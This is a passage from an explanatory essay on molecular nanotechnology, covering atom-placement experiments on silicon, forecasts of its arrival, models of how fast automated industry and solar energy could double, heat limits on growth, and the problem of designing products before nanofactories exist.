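Two preprints from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have since reported some progress. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A scanning tunneling microscope usually has one sharp needle above a flat surface. The team reversed this, using a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with upright molecules, each of which served as a tool.

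Each tool has three legs, a small cage of carbon with a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from the target site on the chip, then the iodine from the tool by raising the voltage. It lined up the chip over the tool, switched off the voltage and brought the two together, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt. Once the carbon pair had bonded to the chip's silicon, the team pulled the chip away. The pair's bond to the germanium usually broke, leaving the pair on the chip.

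This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team then put a second pair beside the first (71 of 73 attempts succeeded) and added another pair to each to make two chains of four atoms (45 of 49, then 27 of 32). Multiplying the four success rates gives about a 70% chance of building the whole eight-atom pattern without an error. The largest pattern Cowie and colleagues show is an X of 18 carbon atoms.

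Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then made a tool to remove silicon atoms, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 degrees above absolute zero and 100 at 77 degrees above. That record doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1 or 2%, but the difference between the two tools is large. The team used the new tool to take out about ten atoms in an L shape and to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step, which is a simple form of error correction.

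These results count against the strong form of Smalley's objection, because stickiness depends on the tool and the surface, and chemists can choose both. The results also show how far there is to go. One of Phoenix's blocks would contain up to 1.4 billion atoms. If the fabricator placed them in pairs and could not correct its mistakes, it would need an error rate of less than one in several hundred million to have a good chance of finishing. The Ottawa team also needed a new tool molecule for each carbon pair. It worked in a vacuum and added the carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Outsiders will find the work hard to check, because the company is seeking to commercialise it and Blue and colleagues have not made their data public.

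Of the six items on the list, the company has made real progress on reliable placement and has the beginnings of a toolkit, since it can add carbon and remove hydrogen and silicon. Neither preprint describes a moving part.

### Drexler's route through proteins

Drexler favours a different starting point. In 1981 he proposed that chemists learn to design proteins, which fold into precise shapes, and use them as the first molecular machinery. In his Open Philanthropy interview he described an early machine of this kind as a 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in liquid. Light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover a reactive spot on the surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach itself there, so the head would not have to carry any material.

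Such a printer would be too floppy to control individual small molecules, but it could make parts for a stiffer one. Later machines would take over the liquid's jobs, such as delivering material and turning it the right way round, until the liquid was no longer needed. Drexler sees this as a continuous progression from soft machines to hard ones. Soft machines are fairly easy to make but hard to design, because floppy molecules are difficult to predict, while hard machines are simple to design but nobody can yet make the parts.

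Progress stalled for decades at the soft end because it was very hard to design a protein that folded as intended. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that this obstacle has "melted away", thanks to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer systems that design them. But Drexler writes that a long chain of developments remains, from engineering systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how fast the work advances.

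Drexler, the person most associated with the idea, describes the breakthrough as a series of steps. Each generation of materials has to exist before anyone can build the next from it, so faster design would save time but wouldn't remove any of the steps. The next stage of the path concerns how much laboratory work each step would need, even with a very capable designer. The work has hardly begun. As of 2022, nobody had used a structure built from proteins to position molecules for assembly in the way Drexler proposes.

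### Guesses about the date

Past forecasts have been too optimistic. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and reported that Drexler's ballpark figure a few years earlier had been 2015. In January 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organised and properly focused effort might produce them in that time. Those ten years have passed, and no such effort is publicly known. Robin Hanson's guess in 2013 was 100 to 300 years.

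A forecast from 2022 is more useful than these because its author, a researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field, spelled out the conditions. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all at somewhere between 20 and 70%. If it is possible, his median date was 2110. He gave a 1 to 2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For the case where such AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

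16% (the AI arrives by 2040) × 50% (the nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (it then follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

He called all of these numbers made up and unstable, but readers can put their own into the formula. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and accepts his other two guesses, gets 12%. He also expected a long period of development that outsiders could see coming, unless AI sped everything up or the microscope route proved surprisingly easy.

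### Sudden jumps in the past

Even if most technologies arrive in stages, history might contain enough sudden jumps to make another one believable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in nearly 40 measures of technological performance, such as ship size, bridge span and explosive power.

AI Impacts compared each new record with the trend before it and expressed the difference in years of earlier progress. If the record for the world's longest bridge had been rising by 10 metres a year, a new bridge 300 metres longer than the trend predicted would be a jump of 30 years. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity if it was worth at least ten years of progress, and as a large one if it was worth at least a hundred. It found ten large jumps that it considered solid, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The findings are evidence that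 jumps happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases where they suspected one.

The ten fall roughly into two kinds. Some were much bigger versions of things people had already built, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858 and the George Washington Bridge in 1931. Others used a new principle or a new kind of machine. These include the first telegraph messages across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. A nanofactory would belong to the second kind.

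The AI Impacts survey measured only performance, and life often changed less suddenly than the records did. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, but regular passenger flights by aeroplane began only in 1939. The superconductor discovered in 1987 needs only cheap liquid nitrogen to cool it, yet most hospital scanners still use older materials and liquid helium. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship. The first Atlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and it took eight years to get a lasting one.

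That second cable, in 1866, did have quick effects. Merchants could learn the price of cotton across the ocean in about a day instead of waiting for a steamship, and they began trading on the news at once. This was possible because both continents already had telegraph networks, offices and operators, and only the link between them was missing. The atomic bomb changed the war with Japan within a month of its first test, but by then the United States had spent three years building factories to make the explosive, and had bombers and trained crews ready. Nuclear electricity had no such preparation, and the first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened nine years after the bomb's first test.

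## How fast factories, energy and materials can multiply

A first nanofactory would have much less already in place to support it than the telegraph cable of 1866 did. Before it could change the world's output, it would have to multiply, and so would the mines, chemical plants, power stations and transport that supply it. The ideal doubling calculation assumes that these suppliers can keep up. Most research on how fast they could grow is about ordinary factories in which AI and robots do the work, but much of it also applies to molecular machines.

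### Output, reinvestment and delay

A factory worth $1 million might make $1 million of goods a year, using $300,000 of materials and power and spending another $100,000 to replace worn-out machines. If the owner always immediately reinvests the surplus, initially $600,000 a year, in more factory capacity, the business grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. Running the machines at night as well would shorten the doubling time. Spending half the surplus on something other than expansion would make it twice as long.

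New machines also take time to ship, install and start up. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series, gives a simple model of this delay. (Damon Binder is a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Let a be the amount of new capital that one unit of capital produces in a year, and L the delay in years before new capital starts work. The growth rate g then satisfies

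g = a × e^(−gL)

With no delay, g simply equals a. A six-month delay gives these doubling times:

| New capital per unit of capital per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 253 days | 360 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

If the machines become a hundred times as productive, the delayed industry grows only about eight times as fast. Growth can still be fast despite a delay, though. Suppose a nanofactory could make its own weight every hour, but each copy had to wait a month for power and feedstock. The number of factories would still double about every four days, because each working factory would make about 730 copies in that month.

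### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

A factory can copy itself at its own pace only if it makes all of its own parts. Engineers call the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself "closure". The best-known attempt to design for closure is the self-replicating lunar factory in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, which Robert Freitas helped edit.

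The team proposed landing a "seed" of about 100 tons on the Moon. Its robots would melt lunar soil into a hard floor, dig up more soil, extract useful elements chemically, and cast and machine parts for more equipment. Solar cells would supply the power. The seed would need about a year to build new equipment equal to its own mass. The team thought it could reach 90 to 96% closure. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are design estimates, since nobody has built such a factory.

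A system that makes nearly all of its own parts eventually grows only as fast as others can supply the rest. At 96% closure, four tons of freight from Earth would become 100 tons of factory, which is a huge saving at first. But after 20 yearly doublings the factory would weigh about 100 million tons, and doubling it again would take another four million tons of chips and bearings. If Earth could send only 4,000 tons a year, the factory could grow by only 100,000 tons a year, however quickly its robots worked.

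Drexler's one-kilogram factory has a similar problem, because it relies on others to produce its feedstock. Unless nanofactories could also make feedstock from air, water and rock, they could multiply only as fast as the chemical industry could supply it.

### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

Robin Hanson doubts that people would want factories with high closure even if they could have them. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001) argues that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or economic independence. Living cells make most of what they need, as small human tribes did until a few centuries ago. The modern world became rich through specialisation, first by towns and then by whole countries. Specialists who work close together get much better at their speciality, and the gains are large enough to pay for shipping parts around the world several times over.

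A household nanofactory that needs only feedstock and a design would give all of this up. Hanson pointed out that, besides controlling atoms, it would have to take any design, work out how to build a plant that could make it, and handle quality control, waste and errors, all in a single box. He thought this needed far better artificial intelligence than anyone had in 2001. He argued that small factories connected to the world economy would improve too and would stay ahead of isolated ones, though he didn't claim that self-sufficient factories were impossible.

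This is a good argument against expecting the first nanofactory to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, but a weaker one if the nanofactory can trade. Much of what specialists know could be copied as software, and a machine can load a new program in moments, whereas a person needs years to learn a new profession. Physical specialisation would be harder to give up, because a plant that makes only silicon wafers will probably make them better than a nanofactory that also makes shoes.

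### Doubling a whole economy in about a year

One way around Hanson's objection is to treat the entire economy as the self-copying machine. An industrial country with access to raw materials comes close to full closure, because its industries together make nearly everything they use. It can't manufacture workers, and Binder asks how fast it could grow if that limit were removed.

He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. As Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter summary of the work, recounts, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. To these tables Binder adds figures for the equipment and buildings each industry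 holds and for how fast they wear out. He then looks for the growth rate g in

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up to produce it, Dx replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate g. Nothing is left over for households. The industries can all expand in step while using up everything they make at only one growth rate. John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate, which is the fastest the given production methods allow.

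With free labour and today's working hours, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets a rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling in 1.1 years. Data from 18 countries give broadly similar answers. This first figure leaves out wages, household consumption, foreign trade and any extra cost of waiting for construction. Binder then puts several of these back, one after another:

| Costs included so far | Doubling time, plants used as now | Doubling time, wartime shifts | Doubling time, no downtime at all |
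| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The cost of the robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. If the robots and the computing were both ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in a year and a half on wartime shifts.

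The industry tables, equipment stocks and working hours are measurements, although in dollars instead of tonnes. The robot's price, the computing needed to replace a worker and the share that households would save are judgements. Binder assumes that somebody has already invented the AI and the robots, and he allows for no new technology after that. The calculation also leaves out land, because no industry produces it.

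Metals would slow this growth only a little. Iron is so plentiful that producing a tonne in an economy ten times as large would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. Copper would be harder to supply. The copper content of the average ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, and a tonne would need 3.3 times as much equipment in the tenfold economy, although aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of the present one would raise the share of recoverable oil already used from about half to 70 to 80%, and that there isn't enough oil for an economy five times as large.

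An economy that switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage would take about 18 months to double on wartime shifts, before counting delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is nowhere near enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. More storage would lengthen the doubling time unless batteries became much cheaper.

The third part of the series relaxes the assumption that robots would run factories exactly as people do. They wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. They also wouldn't need machines that last 30 years. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in that time, so for nearly all of its life a machine's output would be too small a share of the economy to matter. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be a better use of steel. Older methods might be better too. A 1947 steel mill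 employed more people but used less equipment per ton of steel, which is a good trade if labour costs almost nothing. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months. He is fairly confident that factories could do without the offices, but much less confident about the cheap machines.

An engineer who commented on that part had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself. Like Binder, he first got a doubling time of about a year. He then imagined shrinking everything to a fifth of its size, so that most processes would run five times as fast, and got about five weeks. His reasoning about size is the same as Drexler's argument for small machines.

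### Starting from the economy that exists

All these doubling times describe an economy already arranged for growth. Machinery makers account for 17% of output in the fastest-growing mix, but only about 1% in the United States. Much of the rest of the US economy is housing, health care, shops and other things that can't be used to build steel mills.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the rearrangement would take if people kept their present standard of living. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors to double, and Binder uses it as the best single measure of the economy's size. If every plant ran around the clock without delays, energy output would first double after 2.4 years. With a six-month construction delay and half of national income going into investment, the first doubling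 would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

Goods might even become scarcer at first. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run because investors would bid against everyone else for machinery, construction workers and materials. He also denies that an industrial explosion would bring instant material abundance. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks possible within a decade or so of full automation. A decade would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it is several hundred times longer than a week.

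### Chips, missing tasks and customers

Binder calculates how fast industry could grow if everyone who controlled it wanted growth above all. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing under Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with him, objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. This seems fair. Binder's answer is that countries and firms compete, so any that held back would soon face rivals with several times their production. This political argument is reasonable, but input-output tables can't confirm it.

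Another objection is that averages can hide a bottleneck. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit total output. In their model, progress on tasks that machines already do adds much less to output if the list of such tasks stops growing. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone who had lost their job could move to the remaining work. This argument works better for carrying boxes than for aligning the mirrors in a chip-making machine, because retraining a lorry driver to align mirrors could take longer than several of Binder's doublings.

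Advanced computer chips are the usual example of a weak link. One reader thought they were plausibly the main obstacle to a yearly doubling, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, so the economy could build more chipmaking capacity than it needs. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in his tables. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists production bottlenecks, regulation and the pace of automation among nine objections to growth about ten times as fast as today's.

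Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't want a new car every other day. Somebody replied that growth doesn't need consumers, because factories can keep building factories, and that rulers might want them for an arms race. Factories could physically keep multiplying this way, but the reader had asked about a future in which people stay in control and want ordinary things. More factories for an arms race would not make those people richer.

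### How quickly energy can pay for itself

Every factory needs power, and power stations take energy to build. A solar panel's energy payback time is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into making it. Binder gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so it has an energy payback time of ten days.

It might seem that a field of these panels would need ten days to double, but it could be a little quicker. A field of 1,000 panels yields 10,000 MJ on the first day, which is enough for 100 more panels, and these can start contributing on the second day. If every bit of energy goes into new panels as soon as it arrives, the field grows at a rate of one tenth per day and doubles in

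10 days × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 days

This is a lower bound, because it treats labour, factories and materials as free and assumes no delays. Even smarter robots could not beat it with the same panels. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran on them alone could not double its energy supply in less than about eight months.

Binder therefore designed a panel to use as little material as possible. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years, but his only has to last one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams, take about 4 MJ to make and deliver about 40 watts averaged over day and night,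 so it would generate the energy used to make the film alone in a little over a day.

Most of the energy cost lies elsewhere. With cables, converters, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to about ten days. The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are young and have had little time to earn it back. Binder's estimate for the growth rate g per day comes from

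g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where the 10.4 is the payback time in days with free factories, and the second term adds the cost of the factories, which rises with the speed of growth. The solution is g ≈ 0.054, or a doubling in 13 days. Construction delays raise it to 16. Versions without batteries or without the long power line come out between 9 and 23 days with the same kinds of delay. Even if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport, the limit would stay between about ten days and a month.

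The figures for the energy needed to make plastic, copper and aluminium come from engineering databases, so that part of the estimate is reliable. The rest depends on a system nobody has built. Researchers have made cells of the right kind that convert 28% of sunlight in the laboratory, but Binder's design requires a mass-produced film that survives a year of weather. The battery's catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. When he substituted the amounts of equipment that today's factories use, the doubling time rose to about a month, which suggests the result doesn't depend heavily on the AI's estimates.

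Materials would also run short after a few doublings. At about 100 terawatts, or five times the world's present energy use, this design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, and a different absorbing layer might remove the need for caesium.

Rapid growth in energy production alone would not make the whole economy double in two weeks. In one version of Binder's model of today's industry, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose supply chains are long and hard to analyse from first principles.

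Nanotechnology would still face most of these constraints. A molecular machine that stored power overnight or sent it across a country would also need batteries and conductors, and Binder thinks this would keep doubling times at weeks. If the machine could collect sunlight and do all its work in the same place, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Three phases of an industrial explosion

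*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a longer path that ends with nanotechnology. In the first phase, AI directs human workers. In the second, AI-directed robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. In the third, very small machines build a wide range of structures. The phases overlap, and each makes growth faster.

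The first phase needs no new machines. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they did and advise them as they went. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people in manual jobs | about 2 times |

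The product is 12, rounded to 10. These factors are based partly on studies that find the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The assumptions that AI could bring everyone up to the top, and that the gains multiply, are judgements.

A tenfold rise in output is probably too optimistic. Some top firms are productive because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers counts part of the gain twice. Binder found that an American factory in the top tenth gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and that better management, technology and training could close only about a third of that gap. A tenfold rise would also take much more power and material, and in Binder's model energy output can't double in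 the first two years.

The note measures the second phase by how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. The latest observed doubling took about six years, in a world where people build the robots and buy them only when they are cheaper than workers. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if robots built robots, the stock would at first double in about a year.

The first method compares the value American manufacturing adds each year with the capital it uses, a ratio of 2.6 to 5.4. At that pace, factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. AI management and night shifts might cut this to a year or less. The second method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But someone would also have to build new robot factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheaper planning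 and engineering might then lower it to about one year. The two estimates agree fairly well with each other and with Binder's, but they aren't fully independent, because Binder suggested the first method and all three use dollar values to estimate how fast machines can physically reproduce.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. In many industries, costs halve each time cumulative production doubles a certain number of times. They guess that the robot stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the stock initially took a year to double, six doublings of the growth rate would cut that time to less than a week. This would take about two years if the stock doubled once before each doubling of the growth rate, six years if it doubled three times, and ten years if it doubled five times.

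In the slower cases, however, the robots would need far more power than the world now uses. There are about five million industrial robots today. Three doublings per improvement would mean 18 doublings in all, or more than a trillion robots. At a kilowatt each, Binder's figure for a humanoid, they would draw some 1,300 terawatts, about 65 times the world's current power use. Five doublings per improvement would mean a billion times as many robots as now, which would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In a quick calculation reported in the note, doubling times fall below a day before the planet runs out of room. That could only be right if robots improved quickly with experience or became much smaller and more energy-efficient.

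Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the top speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Animals show that complicated, self-directing machines can copy themselves quickly, but their closure is poor because they rely on other organisms for energy and materials. A fruit fly needs fruit from a tree that took years to grow and has already collected the energy and made the sugars. Algae are a better comparison because they need little more than light, water, air and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. Binder replies that algae can't generate electricity, send power over long distances or hold up a building. The biological evidence makes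 a doubling time of days believable for some self-copying systems, but not yet for any that could replace a steelworks.

### Six doublings to a warmer planet

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Reaching 1% of that, or 1,200 terawatts, would take a 60-fold increase in energy use, which is about six doublings. That would take six years at one doubling a year, or 12 weeks at one every two weeks. Heat on that scale from nuclear or fossil power might eventually warm the planet by a degree or two, apart from any effect of carbon dioxide.

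Solar panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But they need space. Binder's film would yield about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, a little more than eight doublings from today. However fast an industry on Earth grows at first, it can't double many more times than that without using less energy for each thing it makes.

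In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas worked out how heat would limit a disaster in which tiny machines eat the living world and turn it into copies of themselves. He assumed they would use about 100 MJ for each kilogram they processed. Working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

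The same energy figure rules out the fastest version of the doubling calculation. If factories grew in six days to match the mass of everything humans have made, their last doubling would release heat about 40 times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. Even if they used a tenth as much energy, they would release heat about four times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight.

Energy would constrain small factories long before it constrained production across the planet. A one-kilogram nanofactory that copied itself every hour, using 100 MJ per kilogram built, would draw 28 kilowatts. Supplying that would take about 700 square metres of Binder's film, weighing about 70 kilograms. A nanofactory that built its own power supply would therefore spend nearly all of its time making solar film, and would take days to double instead of an hour.

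These limits leave ample room for consumer goods. With 1,200 terawatts at 100 MJ per kilogram, factories could make about 380 billion tonnes of products a year, or some 46 tonnes per person. Freitas's family of four uses less than two tonnes of food and other non-durable goods a year. Factories would need two or three years to match the mass of everything humans have ever made.

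## Designing and testing what the factories will make

A family with a nanofactory might have enough energy and material for tonnes of new goods, but the machine could make only what somebody had designed. Drexler compares it to a computer, a single machine that has replaced the typewriter, the television, the drawing board and the record player. Computers took over those jobs one by one, as programmers wrote software for each. At first, a nanofactory might have only one design to work from, the design for another nanofactory.

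Designs for personal factories would also have to cover the entire production process. In an ordinary factory, workers notice when a part jams or a batch comes out wrong, and they fix it. Hanson pointed out in 2003 that personal factories would be much less attractive if people often had to step in like this. He thought making designs this complete might be a lot more expensive.

### An artificial hip, from requirements to revision

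Suppose a company wants to use a nanofactory to make a better artificial hip. It first sets the requirements. The joint has to carry several times the patient's weight, survive about a million steps a year, and last 25 years without harming the bone around it. Engineers then choose an architecture, such as a ball on a stem that fits into the thigh bone, and a cup in the pelvis for the ball to turn in. They divide this into parts and choose a material for each. A simulation predicts that the neck of the stem will crack, so they make it thicker. But a thicker neck hits the rim of the cup sooner, so the patient can't bend as far, and the engineers have to change the cup too.

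The nanofactory then makes a prototype in an hour or so. Laboratories test hips in machines that imitate walking, typically for five million steps at about one step a second, which takes about 58 days. Running the machine much faster would heat the joint and change how it wears. If the cup fails, the engineers revise the design and start again. Ten rounds would take about ten hours of manufacturing and more than a year and a half of testing.

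The company could save time by making a thousand versions of the hip and a thousand test machines, then testing all the versions at once. This would help if the engineers knew what to vary, but not if the fault appeared only in patients. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip that about 93,000 people had received. If the surgeon had set the cup at a steep angle, the ball could rub against the cup's edge and shed metal particles, and some patients' tissue reacted badly to them. The National Joint Registry for England and Wales found that about one in eight of these hips needed replacing within five years.

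| Question about the hip | How engineers find out | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the parts fit together? | Geometry on a computer | Minutes |
| Will the stem bear the load? | Simulation, then a bench test | Hours to weeks |
| How fast does the cup wear? | Five million simulated steps | Two months |
| Does the body tolerate the worn particles? | Animals, then patients | Months to years |
| Does the joint stay fixed for 25 years? | Patients | Up to 25 years |

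### Designing before the factory exists

Drexler's main answer to this delay is design-ahead, which means designing products before the machines that could make them exist. Engineers already know the relevant physics well enough to predict the behavior of many of these products. If a design takes eight years and engineers begin ten years before the breakthrough, it will be finished two years before the breakthrough. The work takes just as long, but no factory sits idle in the meantime. If enough engineers did this, Nick Bostrom's 1998 guess that design would hold nanotechnology back for several years would be wrong.

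There are precedents. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, says that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries early when they could reason about the technology in technical terms, but that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many of the next century's inventions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of Robert Goddard, who described in 1919 how a rocket could send a small payload to the Moon. Crewed Moon rockets designed in the 1930s and 1940s then included many features that the Apollo programme later adopted.

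The book's other example is Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, in 1821 and had detailed plans for a programmable computer by 1834. He never completed either machine. Historians built a full Difference Engine in 1991, and it worked, which is good evidence that a design can be sound long before anyone builds it. But when Konrad Zuse built the first programmable digital computer in 1941, he used about 2,600 electrical relays instead of Babbage's brass gears, so a complete set of drawings for a brass computer would have been of little use by then.

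Freitas and Merkle draw a more hopeful lesson from Babbage. They think a wider search for designs could have produced a computer almost a century earlier, because telegraph companies were already using relays in the 1850s. They expect early designs to improve through criticism. For example, if a chemist said she could make components A and B but not C, the designers would look for a version without C. Freitas and Merkle also mention that a committee of British scientists decided in 1878 not to recommend building Babbage's computer, partly because the design was incomplete, so nobody could tell whether it would work or what it would cost.

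Design-ahead works best when calculation can replace most of the testing. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* discusses a tiny electronic switch that nobody can yet make, with a carbon-nanotube gate of 1,774 atoms. An accurate quantum calculation on that many atoms is slow, so the article suggests searching widely with a faster, rougher method and using the accurate one only on the designs that survive. But the rough method may reject a better design than the ones it keeps. Accurate methods can also be wrong, since the two simulations of Merkle and Freitas's carbon-placing tool gave very different results.

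Engineers can guard against such errors by choosing designs that don't depend on exact numbers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends designs with many similar alternatives that would also work, built from modules that engineers can replace separately, and warns against being too clever. If a bearing works at any stiffness within a wide range, a 10% error in the calculated stiffness doesn't matter. A robust design will usually perform worse than the best possible one, but a little extra weight would be acceptable in a product made of diamond.

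The calculations still need checking against experiments, but *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) found only a handful of relevant published ones. Rintamaki hoped to repeat one of them, in which a team removed and deposited single silicon atoms. He gave himself three months, a deadline he called extremely ambitious.

Computers are probably the best candidates for design-ahead. Chip designers decide exactly what each circuit should do and can check most of its logic before anyone makes the chip. Artificial hips are much worse candidates, because they have to work inside a body that nobody designed. Engineers could answer the first question in the table, and much of the second, decades before a nanofactory existed. They could start on the third and fourth with ordinary prototypes, but only if existing factories could make something close to the final material.

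### A programmable chip in 1957

Chris Phoenix offered a thought experiment about why people might not design ahead even where they could. If somebody took a modern programmable chip back to 1957, engineers would have neither the tools to program it nor a reason to invest in making those tools.

IBM had only just released Fortran, one of the first languages that let people write programs in something like ordinary algebra. To use the chip, engineers would have had to set an enormous number of tiny switches, and working out the settings takes software that needs a fairly powerful computer. They could have started writing simple tools, but no manager would have paid for years of this work without knowing what the chip was good for, and engineers needed the tools to find that out.

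A company that designs products for nanofactories has the same problem. It earns nothing until the factories exist, and forecasts of that date differ by a century or more. A patent lasts about 20 years, so it could easily expire before the company had sold anything. Private firms are therefore unlikely to build up a large stock of finished designs while the breakthrough looks distant.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because the chip arrives in 1957 without warning, while a nanofactory would probably follow years of visible progress. Engineers also already have good software for drawing shapes, calculating stresses and laying out circuits, and investors might put a lot of money into design as soon as somebody had a working fabricator. But by Phoenix's schedule, the factory could follow the fabricator in as little as 40 days, which is less time than a single wear test of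 an artificial hip takes.

### Machines that design

Design-ahead would be more attractive if design took less work, and Drexler expected computers to make that happen. *Engines of Creation* describes the "silicon compilers" of the 1980s, programs that turned a statement of what a chip should do into a detailed layout with little or no human help. The same job had once taken designers many months. Drexler thought engineers would increasingly just state goals and choose among the machine's solutions. Automated engineering would therefore bring the assembler sooner and make the leap after it larger, because more designs would be ready.

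His most striking example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter a national tournament of a naval war game with 200 pages of rules. The program ran overnight, designing fleets and testing them in simulated battles, and in the mornings Lenat discarded the bad ones. The other players laughed at the resulting fleet, but Lenat won the tournament with it. He won again in 1982 under new rules. He credited himself with about 60% of the results and the program with about 40%.

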